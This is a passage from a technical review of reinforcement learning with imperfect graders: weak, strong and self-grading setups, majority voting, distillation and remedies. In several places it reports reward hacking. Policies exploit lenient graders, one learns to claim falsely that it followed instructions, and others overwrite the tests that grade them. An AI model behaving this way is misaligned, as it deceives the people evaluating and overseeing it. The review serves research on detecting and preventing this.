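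The problem is worse if the grader's own answers serve as the answer key. If 70% of them are right, a perfect policy scores 70% and an exact copy of the grader scores 100%, so anyone relying on that key would conclude that no policy can beat the grader.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) contains a real example. It trained a policy against several deliberately degraded graders and scored every response with an exact checker for comparison. The policy started at 0.731 on the exact check. Training with one of the degraded graders raised this to 0.875 in one run and 0.840 in another, close to the 0.838 and 0.905 it reached when trained with the exact checker. Yet at the end of training, the degraded grader gave the policy scores of only 0.619 and 0.458. The degraded grader's scores were for training tasks and the exact checker's were for new tasks, but a policy would normally do better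 on its training tasks, so this difference can't explain why the degraded grader's scores were lower.

A grader can also overstate progress. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the weak grader's score kept rising after the reference panel's score had levelled off. Only an independent test can show which of the two is happening. A developer can use a sample of trusted labels to correct the grader's scores, but if the grader is no more accurate than the policy, this can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

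### A 4B grader and a 30B grader

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on their Python problems with two language models as graders. The graders read each program and its unit tests and predicted which tests it would pass, without running any code. The table shows how the policy scored on new problems when the researchers ran the tests.

| Source of the training reward | Best score | Final score |
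|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

With the 4B grader, the policy peaked at step 39, at about half of the best gain from training on real test results. The policy then got worse while the grader's scores kept rising. With the 30B grader, the policy achieved over 90% of that gain and barely declined afterwards.

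Both graders accepted more than 90% of true passes, but the 4B grader also accepted more failures. That fits the discrimination limit, and the later decline looks like reward hacking. But Plesner and colleagues ran each grader only once, and each graded a different policy's programs during training. A policy that writes worse programs gives its grader more failures to accept by mistake, so part of the difference between the graders could be an effect of the policies' performance rather than a cause of it.

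The experiment shows that the choice of grader can matter a great deal even when both graders recognise nearly all the right answers. It doesn't show that a grader must be bigger than its policy in every sense, because the larger grader has more total parameters than the policy but activates only 3 billion of them per token.

No single level of accuracy separates useful graders from harmful ones, because a grader's effect also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which graders that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the weakest grader that Plesner and colleagues trained with, LFM2 24B, agreed poorly with stronger models about medical answers. A policy with 8 billion parameters still improved on hard questions when trained with it, while one with 1.7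 billion ended well below its starting point.

### A policy that passed its grader

The best evidence that a policy can become better than its grader would be a policy that scores below the grader on an independent test before training and above it afterward. Few experiments include this comparison. InstructGPT surely wrote better than its much smaller grader, but it probably did before training too.

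Feng and colleagues' results with Direct-OPD come closest to showing that a policy can become better than its grader. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B started slightly behind the small model that scored its text and finished 7.0 and 5.7 points ahead, respectively. Simply copying the small model would not explain that lead.

Although the margins are small for exams of 30 problems and the two models are almost the same size, the policy ended up better than the model that scored it. Only the small model's own training had used correct answers.

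In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained policies to follow instructions, using a language model's verdicts on whether responses met each requirement in a prompt. They tested the policies on IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether a response followed its instructions. Scores rose by as much as 11.1 points, although the training reward did not use those rules. This shows that gains from an imperfect grader can hold up on an independent test, but not that the policy became better than the grader.

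### When the policy grades itself

A model may be better at checking answers than at writing them, so it could in principle improve by grading itself. But it is also likely to accept its own mistakes. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, one of the graders was Qwen3 8B, the same model the policy started from. It agreed fairly well with three stronger models about which medical criteria a response met, with an F1 score of about 0.76. F1 combines the share of the grader's acceptances that were correct with the share of met criteria that it accepted. Yet the policy ended up worse than before training. Gemma 4 26B also had an F1 of 0.76 on the hard questions, and training with it produced one of the best policies. Plesner and colleagues didn't establish why self-grading failed, but a plausible explanation is that the grader and the policy shared mistakes, which an overall agreement score wouldn't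 reveal.

Dash and colleagues tried a version in which one model was both policy and grader throughout, so every update changed both. The model could then earn more reward by writing better responses or by grading more leniently. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, because the grader ends up approving almost everything.

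Freezing the grader isn't a complete solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards a policy for being confident in its own answers. When a frozen copy of the model measured confidence, the policy learned to exploit that copy after about 100 steps. A version that measured the current policy's confidence lasted all 150 steps of the same experiment, but other researchers saw it collapse in longer runs.

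Majority voting removes the separate grader. The policy answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the answer key, and every response that matches it earns a reward. The only signal is how often the policy's answers agree, so there is no longer any gap between producing an answer and recognising one.

Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment only 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so even when the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it and correctly earn nothing. But rewards can be mostly correct and still favor wrong answers. Suppose 20% of the responses to a question give the same wrong answer, 10% give the right one, and the other 70% are scattered among other wrong answers. The scattered answers correctly earn nothing,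 so 70% of the rewards are correct. But every rewarded response is wrong and every right response earns nothing, so $J$ is negative.

Majority voting can still produce large gains at first. Training on small sets of questions, or on unlabelled test questions, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model may have seen some of the exam in pretraining, which could account for part of the gain. The rest probably came from the model giving its usual answers more consistently. If a policy gets a problem right 60% of the time, voting can raise that to 100%.

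The same process can eliminate correct minority answers. Suppose the policy gets a second problem right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Voting will push its accuracy on that problem towards zero. Its average over the two problems still rises, from 45% to 50%, though it can no longer solve one of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which this kind of training lost 21.6% of problems and added only 0.7%, while average accuracy on the first attempt stayed level or rose.

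Unless what the policy learns on one question carries over to others, its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of problems on the harder AIME 2024, so training on the majority vote would reinforce wrong answers on those problems.

Long runs on large training sets tend to end in collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison of several rewards that a policy can calculate on its own, including majority voting. All of them eventually led to collapse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its responses increasingly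 agreed with one another.

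## What limits the policy when the grader is the stronger model?

A company with a large model often wants a good small one too, so it uses the large model to produce labels, scores or rubrics for training the small one. A very inaccurate grader can ruin the policy, but once the grader is reasonably good, extra accuracy predicts little about how good the policy becomes. Progress then depends more on whether the scores distinguish the policy's better attempts from its worse ones, what the rubric encourages, and how much a small model can learn from a large one.

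### Twelve graders and three sizes of policy

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner and colleagues tested whether a more accurate grader trains a better policy. They had 52 models grade answers to hard medical questions, then chose 12 of them as graders for training. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,600 medical tasks from HealthBench. In separate runs, they also trained the 8B policy on legal and financial tasks from PRBench, a set of professional questions with expert-written rubrics.

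Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were the evaluation graders. They marked a sample of answers to measure how well each training grader agreed with them, and later scored the trained policies on other tasks. The table shows averages over the three graders for a mix of hard and easier medical tasks. Agreement is an F1 score. GDPval, a separate benchmark of professional work, is included to measure general ability.

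| Training grader | GDPval | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1115 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 549 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 832 | 0.79 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1205 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 822 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
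| Gemma 4 26B | 1013 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 499 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1045 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Ministral 14B | 657 | 0.70 | 0.41 | – | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 725 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 862 | 0.60 | 0.38 | – | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 239 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

A grader's general ability predicted its policy's score better than its agreement did. Across the 12 graders, the 8B policy's score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's GDPval score and only 0.3 with its agreement. (On the hard tasks alone, the figures were about 0.8 and 0.6.) For example, GPT oss 20B had the second-highest agreement, but its 8B policy scored 0.37, while Grok 4.20 had much lower agreement and its policy scored 0.46. This suggests that a more capable grader may help in ways that a test of its verdicts doesn't measure, though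 Plesner and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and a pattern among 12 graders could be a coincidence.

LFM2 24B and Qwen3 8B were again unusually damaging graders. With LFM2 24B as the grader, the 1.7B policy's answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one. Qwen3 8B ruined policies of all three sizes, so self-grading can't fully explain its failure, though all three policies came from its own model family. It also failed to return a verdict on 8% of criteria during screening, so part of the problem may have been technical.

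The smaller policies gained less than the paper's title might suggest. Only Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Gemini 3 Flash improved the 4B and 1.7B policies on the mixed tasks, though most graders improved them on the hard tasks. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the 4B policy rose from 0.15 to 0.31 on the hard tasks, but its mixed score implies that it fell from about 0.52 to 0.47 on the easier ones. Gemma 4 31B had the highest agreement of the 12 graders, so more accurate grading might not have prevented this drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 40 easier tasks.

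### What the cheap graders saved

Plesner and colleagues also estimated how much a developer would lose by choosing a cheap grader for the 8B policy. Averaged over the three subjects, always using Gemma 4 26B gave scores 1.0 point below those from using the best available grader, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the evaluation graders. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy gave scores 2.7 points below the best and reduced the grading cost by 99.7%.

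Grading the 96,000 responses in a full medical run would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $43 with Gemma 4 26B, at the prices in the paper. A developer could instead run Gemma on its own hardware, which would take about 14 hours on one H100 chip.

Some losses were larger than the averages. On the mixed medical tasks, the policy trained with the cheapest acceptable grader finished 6.2 points behind the best policy and achieved less than half of the available improvement. Plesner and colleagues also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing which graders had trained the best policies, which a developer with new tasks wouldn't know.

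No policy trained with an evaluation grader, because that would have cost too much. The savings are therefore what a developer avoids spending, and the experiments don't show how much better a policy might have become for $12,800. They also lacked controlled repeats, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance, and they covered only one family of policies and one GRPO recipe.

A cheap grader can still be accurate. Gemma 4 31B agreed with the three expensive evaluation graders on 86% of medical criteria, on average, which is about as often as two of those graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with each other (84%). The experiment is therefore better evidence that good grading has become cheap than that a policy can be trained on inaccurate grades without harm.

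### How accurate is accurate enough?

A grader can be too inaccurate to use even when it is given the correct answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well graders compare a response with a reference answer, then used five of them to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics. The policy improved clearly with gpt-oss-20b (94.8% accurate on their test) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%), but less accurate graders could leave it worse than before training. Gupta and Joshi summarise this study as showing harm at 81% accuracy or below and improvement at 92% or above.

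Nobody tested a grader between those two figures, so grading could become useful at any point between them. That point could also depend on the kind of errors the grader makes. Half the responses in the VerifyBench test are right and half are wrong, so an accuracy of 81% corresponds to a $J$ of 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. Random errors at that level should slow the policy's learning without making the policy worse. The harm therefore probably came from systematic errors, and Yan and colleagues also attribute it to bias in the rewards. The test used responses from other models, so the graders' accuracy on the policy's own answers may have differed.

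Measuring a grader's accuracy is more reliable than inferring it from the model's size. On the same test, Llama-3.3-70B scored 83.3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 92.0%.

Once a grader is accurate enough to avoid derailing training, large further gains in its accuracy can have small effects on the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, which was far more accurate than a rule-based checker. Using it for training raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points. In another case they review, a grader that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test, yet it trained better policies.

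The choice of grader still matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five graders that all used the same rubrics. The untrained policy scored 25.7% on the English part of HealthBench, and the trained ones scored between 29.6% and 33.9%, so the best grader produced about twice the gain of the worst. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the policies ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

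How well a grader trained a policy could depend on the subject. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained one of the two best medical policies but the worst science policy. GPT-4o-mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their weak grader, did well in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers in this study, which might have favoured the policy it had trained, but the ranking stayed similar when GLM-5.3-Flash marked them instead.

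### Correct verdicts and longer answers

A policy can also learn bad habits from a grader that judges each criterion accurately. In Plesner and colleagues' financial runs, GPT oss 120B agreed with the evaluation graders on about 90% of criteria, nearly the highest rate in that subject. Policies trained with six other graders scored 0.45 or 0.46, but the one trained with GPT oss 120B scored 0.38. During its training, the share of its answers that reached the 5,000-token limit rose from 9% to 96%.

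Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect with the same grader, gpt-oss-120b. The policy they trained with it scored 32.2% on HealthBench when it could write up to 8,192 tokens. In a separate test with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, 97% of its answers hit the limit and it scored 20.8%, below the untrained policy's 26.6%.

Every grader in the legal and financial experiments led to longer answers, and by the end of training 35% to 96% of them were cut off. The likely cause, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-grader runs, is that longer answers meet more criteria, and an accurate grader correctly credits each one. More accurate grading wouldn't fix this, but a length penalty can. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, a penalty made answers much shorter and raised the score under the 1,000-token limit from 29.6% to 31.4%.

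A strong model can introduce problems when it writes the rubrics. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one.

### An accurate grader that teaches nothing

Reinforcement learning needs differences between scores. Suppose a policy writes four essays that deserve 61, 64, 66 and 69 out of 100. A grader that marks on a scale of one to five gives all four a 3. Each mark is reasonable, but all four advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from these essays.

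A less accurate grader gives the same essays 40, 70, 60 and 80. Its marks are further from the true ones, and it puts the middle two essays in the wrong order. But the GRPO advantages are −1.52, +0.51, −0.17 and +1.18, so training favours the best essay and discourages the worst. For this group, its scores therefore give a better training signal than the more accurate grader's.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this problem mathematically. They define reward variance as the variance of a grader's scores over the responses that a particular policy is likely to write. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a grader that gives response $y$ the score $r(x,y)$, it is

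$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score. Accuracy, in their sense, is the share of pairs of responses that the grader puts in the right order. A grader can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no reward variance, if its scores are all nearly the same.

The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. In a simplified model where each possible response has its own adjustable probability, a policy can improve arbitrarily more slowly with a perfectly accurate grader than with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

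To test this with language models, the researchers treated one high-quality reward model as the true standard. They trained Pythia-2.8B as the policy with that standard and with several other graders, after putting the scores on a common scale. One grader ranked every response as the standard did but gave scores that were closer together.

| Grader | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's responses in the right order |
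|---|---|---|
| True ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |
| The true standard itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| Five trained graders | 0.314–0.630 | 59–66% |

The compressed grader improved the policy more slowly than less accurate graders did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained graders improved the policy more, as measured by the true standard, than training on that standard directly did. With longer training, progress under the trained graders levelled off sooner and quality could fall because of reward hacking, so accuracy matters more the longer training continues.

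After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a measure combining variance and accuracy. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, though this was largely due to the deliberately compressed grader.

GRPO makes it easier to learn from scores that are close together, but only partly solves the problem. If a grader scores four responses 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, a method that subtracts the average of the other scores produces advantages no larger than 0.002. GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gets advantages of up to 1.34, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This division also magnifies grading noise, and an error of 0.002 could change the order of the responses.

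Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best grader for one model may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four publicly available graders and found that different policies had different best graders, judged by the gain in true quality. One grader had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised the grader's own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much.

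A small policy may fail too often to learn from a large, strict grader. If the policy solves a type of problem 5% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 66% chance of containing no correct answer. The policy learns nothing from such a group under strict right-or-wrong grading, although a rubric with partial credit may still separate the better failures from the worse ones.

### Long solutions and small students

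A stronger model can get around that problem by writing solutions for the policy to imitate, but a small policy has to be able to follow them. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that students with up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning or from larger teachers. They learned more from a mixture of long and short solutions, or of solutions from larger and smaller teachers, than from either kind alone.

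A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose one teacher solves 80% of problems with 20-step solutions, and a better teacher solves 95% with 60-step solutions. A student learns both methods but carries out each step correctly only 99% of the time. It completes 20 steps without an error 82% of the time, and 60 steps 55% of the time. It therefore solves about 65% of problems with the first teacher's method (0.80 × 0.82) but only 52% with the second's (0.95 × 0.55). In practice, long solutions often include checks that catch mistakes, so the penalty should be smaller, but a small model also has to learn how to use those checks.

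*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) also cites findings that small students get sharply worse after training on even a small amount of data with long solutions, and that the strongest teacher isn't always the most useful. In its own experiments, which blended models in different proportions to make teachers that reason more or less, students typically learned most from an intermediate blend. Larger students seem to cope better, as the 7B and 14B students of Yuan and colleagues did with long solutions from a 1.5B teacher.

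### When a better teacher gives a worse student

The same reversal can occur when the student copies a teacher's token probabilities instead of its finished solutions. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) tested students and teachers of many sizes and found that improving the teacher improved the student only up to a point, after which it made the student worse. The paper calls this the capacity gap and attributes it to a difference in how much the two models can learn, which depends on more than their relative size.

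They also worked out when imitation is a better use of compute than ordinary training. If the teacher already exists, or will teach many students, imitation is better up to a level of compute that grows with the size of the student. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is usually better.

Copying a model can be better than learning from real data, partly because a good teacher has already averaged out much of the noise. Suppose a student estimates a single number from 100 measurements, each with an error variance of 1. Their average has an expected squared error of 0.01. A teacher that averages 10,000 such measurements has an expected squared error of 0.0001, and a student that copies its answer gets the same accuracy from one label. But more labels from this teacher won't reduce the error further, whereas a million real measurements would reduce it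 to 0.000001.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in linear regression. A strong teacher helps its student pick up fine patterns that the student couldn't distinguish from noise in the raw data. The paper divides the student's error into three parts: a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on by the teacher, and error from the student's own training. A better teacher can pass on less noise, but it can't teach a pattern that the student's features can't represent.

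### Teacher hacking

Copying a teacher too closely can also make a student worse. Suppose a word should follow a sentence 70% of the time, but the teacher gives it a probability of 80%. A student that starts at 50% moves towards 80% during training. When it reaches 70%, it is exactly right and better than its teacher. If training continues, its prediction becomes less accurate even though the training loss keeps falling, because the loss measures how closely it matches the teacher.

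Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues named this problem in their 2025 paper *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. The true probabilities of real language are unknown, so they used one language model as a stand-in for them. They trained a teacher to imitate that model and a student to imitate the teacher. When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of responses, it eventually became less like the original model even as it became more like the teacher. Generating new responses during training largely prevented this, and the researchers identify data diversity as the main reason.

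Teacher hacking resembles reward hacking but is probably easier to contain. A policy that hacks a grader can end up writing nonsense, while the worst outcome of teacher hacking, at least on text like the training data, is that the student becomes a copy of its teacher. That would usually be welcome when the teacher is a much stronger model.

However, imitation can prepare a policy for later reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from a teacher's worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. The models then went through reinforcement learning in which they could overwrite the tests that graded them. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true performance only levelled off. The counts are too small to show that imitation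 made cheating more likely, but the collapse in performance suggests that developers should check a strong teacher's solutions for cheating before using them.

### Imitation and scoring compared

Imitation ties the policy to the teacher's level more directly than scoring does, because scoring doesn't train the policy to copy the teacher. But a small policy may be so far below the teacher that this limit hardly matters. Imitation then has the advantage of giving the policy a detailed target for every token, even on problems it can't yet solve. That helps explain how much computing time the Qwen team saved by training small models this way. A developer could reasonably start with imitation and switch to scoring once the policy can solve some problems on its own.

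The experiments of Liu and colleagues allow a rough comparison between learning by imitation and learning from scores. Their policies started from the same base model as Alibaba's finished Qwen3-4B but learned from rubric scores, while Qwen3-4B learned partly by imitating larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3-4B scored 30.7% on HealthBench, and four of the five graders produced a policy that beat it, one by only 0.2 points. Because these policies were trained on medical questions and Qwen3-4B is a general-purpose model, the comparison shows what focused training with scores can achieve, but not that scoring is the better method overall.

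There is little evidence of a student passing a clearly stronger teacher. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which students outperformed teachers with the same design, but those teachers weren't stronger models. The most suggestive case is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, which outscored Ultra, one of its teachers, on a chat benchmark, but it also learned from other teachers. The comparisons of graders in medicine and science tested how well the graders marked answers, not how well they would have answered the same questions, so they don't settle whether a student can pass a stronger teacher.

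## What makes a weaker grader more useful?

The remedies with the best evidence give a weak grader something more reliable than its own judgement, such as a source document, the output of a program, a formal proof or another model's criticism. A developer can also correct the scores statistically, but only if the grading errors are close to random. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors at once, so the best remedy depends on which errors the grader makes.

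### More information for the grader

A grader that can't answer a question may still be able to compare a response with a correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much better at grading questions it had got wrong when it was given a reference answer written by a person. For the many questions that have no short correct answer, the grader can compare the response with a source document instead.

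Bhattarai and colleagues took their documents from a US government archive of about 100,000 scientific and technical texts. A large model turned these into questions and rubrics. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while GPT-OSS-20B graded its response using the rubric and the relevant passage. The grader therefore didn't need prior knowledge of the subject to detect a claim that contradicted the passage, and the policy could not copy from the passage.

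On new questions, the policy's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A version fine-tuned on answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. But GPT-OSS-20B graded the answers both in training and in this test, so reward hacking could account for some of the rise. The team had not yet compared GPT-OSS-20B's grades with those of people or other graders, and reported only one training run.

Tests with known answers are better evidence. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond. GPQA questions have four options, so the policy's starting score there was no better than guessing, and part of the gain may come from answering in the expected format. The team didn't train a policy with a grader that couldn't see the passage, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

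Some requirements are easier to check by running code than by reading. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) built ReVeR, a grader made of two 4-billion-parameter models. One reads the user's instruction and writes a rubric of hard rules, such as a word limit, and principles, such as vivid language. The other grades each response and can run up to three Python programs to check it. Each hard rule is worth one point and all the principles together are worth less than one, so the principles affect the ranking only among responses that meet the same number of hard rules.

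In one example, the user asked for the letter p to appear at least 15 times. ReVeR's program counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other, and ReVeR preferred the first in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, an 8-billion-parameter grader that only reads the responses, preferred the second every time.

Liu and Wang then used each grader to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. With ReVeR, the policy's average over several instruction-following and chat benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 57.4. With Rubric-ARM it fell to 51.8, because the policy had learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. On IFEval, 56 of its 541 responses did so explicitly, compared with one before training and at most two with ReVeR. Such a claim can mislead a grader that only reads the response, but it doesn't affect checks such as counting the words.

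The tools probably don't explain the whole difference. A second 8-billion-parameter grader without tools raised the average to 55.1, and the policy trained with it hardly ever claimed compliance. ReVeR also wrote its rubrics differently and scored responses one at a time, whereas both larger graders compared pairs. It had also learned to grade from about 61,000 examples produced by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Running code helps catch errors in counting, formatting and arithmetic, but the small model still has to judge whether a passage is vivid by reading it.

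### A second check on the doubtful verdicts

A second grader takes less compute if it checks only the verdicts that the first one tends to get wrong. Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that one widely used checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Early in training, it rejected every response to half of the problems, although only 35% had no correct response. These errors wasted many problems that the policy could have learned from.

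TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checks an answer only after the rule has rejected it. Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 examples labelled by larger models, then used it to train two 7-billion-parameter policies. With TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 51.8% with the rule alone, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 60.0%, compared with 57.2%. Adding TinyV increased the time per training step by only 6%. A version that reasoned before deciding gave similar results but lengthened a training run from 18.7 hours to 53.7.

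The conditions favoured TinyV. The team trained on questions where the rule was known to reject right answers, and built one of the four benchmarks from hard-to-check questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 10 points on that benchmark, but changed by only −1.2 to +1.0 points on the other three. TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can't correct the rule's false positives and can add its own. Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unreported.

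*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a second grader only when the rule rejects every response in a group. Before training, the rule rejected every response on more than 40% of the MATH problems for both policies. The second grader is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, and this credit is compared with the group's average. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy over six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion.

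Gupta and Joshi report that one policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied the whole reward. VeriGate limits this risk by using the rule's reward wherever the rule can tell the responses apart. A trick that raises every score in a group by the same amount also gains nothing, although one that only some responses use can still raise their reward. VeriGate's main weakness is that it relies on the process reward model for the hardest problems, and Agrawal and colleagues found that the model gave low scores to many correct solutions on harder problem sets.

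### Formal proofs of majority answers

Majority voting reinforces the policy's most common answer even when it is wrong. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test based on Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a program can check every step of a proof. The policy answers each problem eight times. Other software translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean and looks for a proof. If Lean accepts one, every response with that answer scores 1 and the others score 0. The method needs only one proof attempt per problem, rather than one per distinct answer.

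The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general knowledge.

| Policy | Before training | Majority voting | Majority answer with proof check | Correct answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

Training with the proof check matched training with correct answers for all three policies. The results depended heavily on the reward given when the search found no proof, which can happen because the answer is wrong or just because the proof is hard to find. The Qwen3 policy averaged 33.48 when the program gave no reward in these cases, but 28.26, well below plain majority voting, when it rewarded the majority answer anyway.

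The team's own rule sets the majority answer aside and favours the more common of the remaining answers. If five responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, each response with 15 gets an advantage of about +1.2, the one with 9 gets −2.3, and those with 12 get almost zero. This stops the policy from settling on an unproved answer. But if 12 was right and the search failed, the update reinforces a wrong answer.

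Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Suppose the problem is to count the pairs of positive whole numbers (x, y) with x + y = 5. There are four, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation also allows (0, 5) and (5, 0), and Lean will accept a proof that the answer is six.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In JURY-RL, only 84.5% of the answers that passed the proof check were right, and Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to steps before the proof, such as translation. When a language model graded the same answers, only 75.9% of those it accepted were right, although it accepted 96.1% of the right answers, compared with 88.0% for the proof check. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements so trivially true that proving them shows nothing about the original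 problem. A proof check therefore removes errors in reasoning but not in translation, and it works only for problems that software can express formally.

Even a poor outside check can help if its influence is limited. Gupta and Joshi describe a tool-based checker for which only 25–39% of the answers it approved were correct. Using it to give some votes more weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using it to discard answers made results worse. In another study they describe, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented majority voting from collapsing, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random.

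### Correcting scores for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a grader makes mistakes, arithmetic can undo their average effect. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use backward correction, which replaces each score $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-} = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

For a grader with 10% false positives ($\rho^+$) and 20% false negatives ($\rho^-$), $J$ is 0.7. An accepted response now scores (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.286 and a rejected one scores (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.143. The grader accepts a right response 80% of the time, so its average score is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts a wrong response 10% of the time, so the average there is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These averages are the same scores an error-free grader would give.

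Ordinary GRPO would cancel the correction, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation undo any shift or change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been under perfect grading.

Without the division, the correction only divides every advantage by $J$. This restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the correction should matter most when training includes such a penalty. It doesn't identify any wrongly graded responses.

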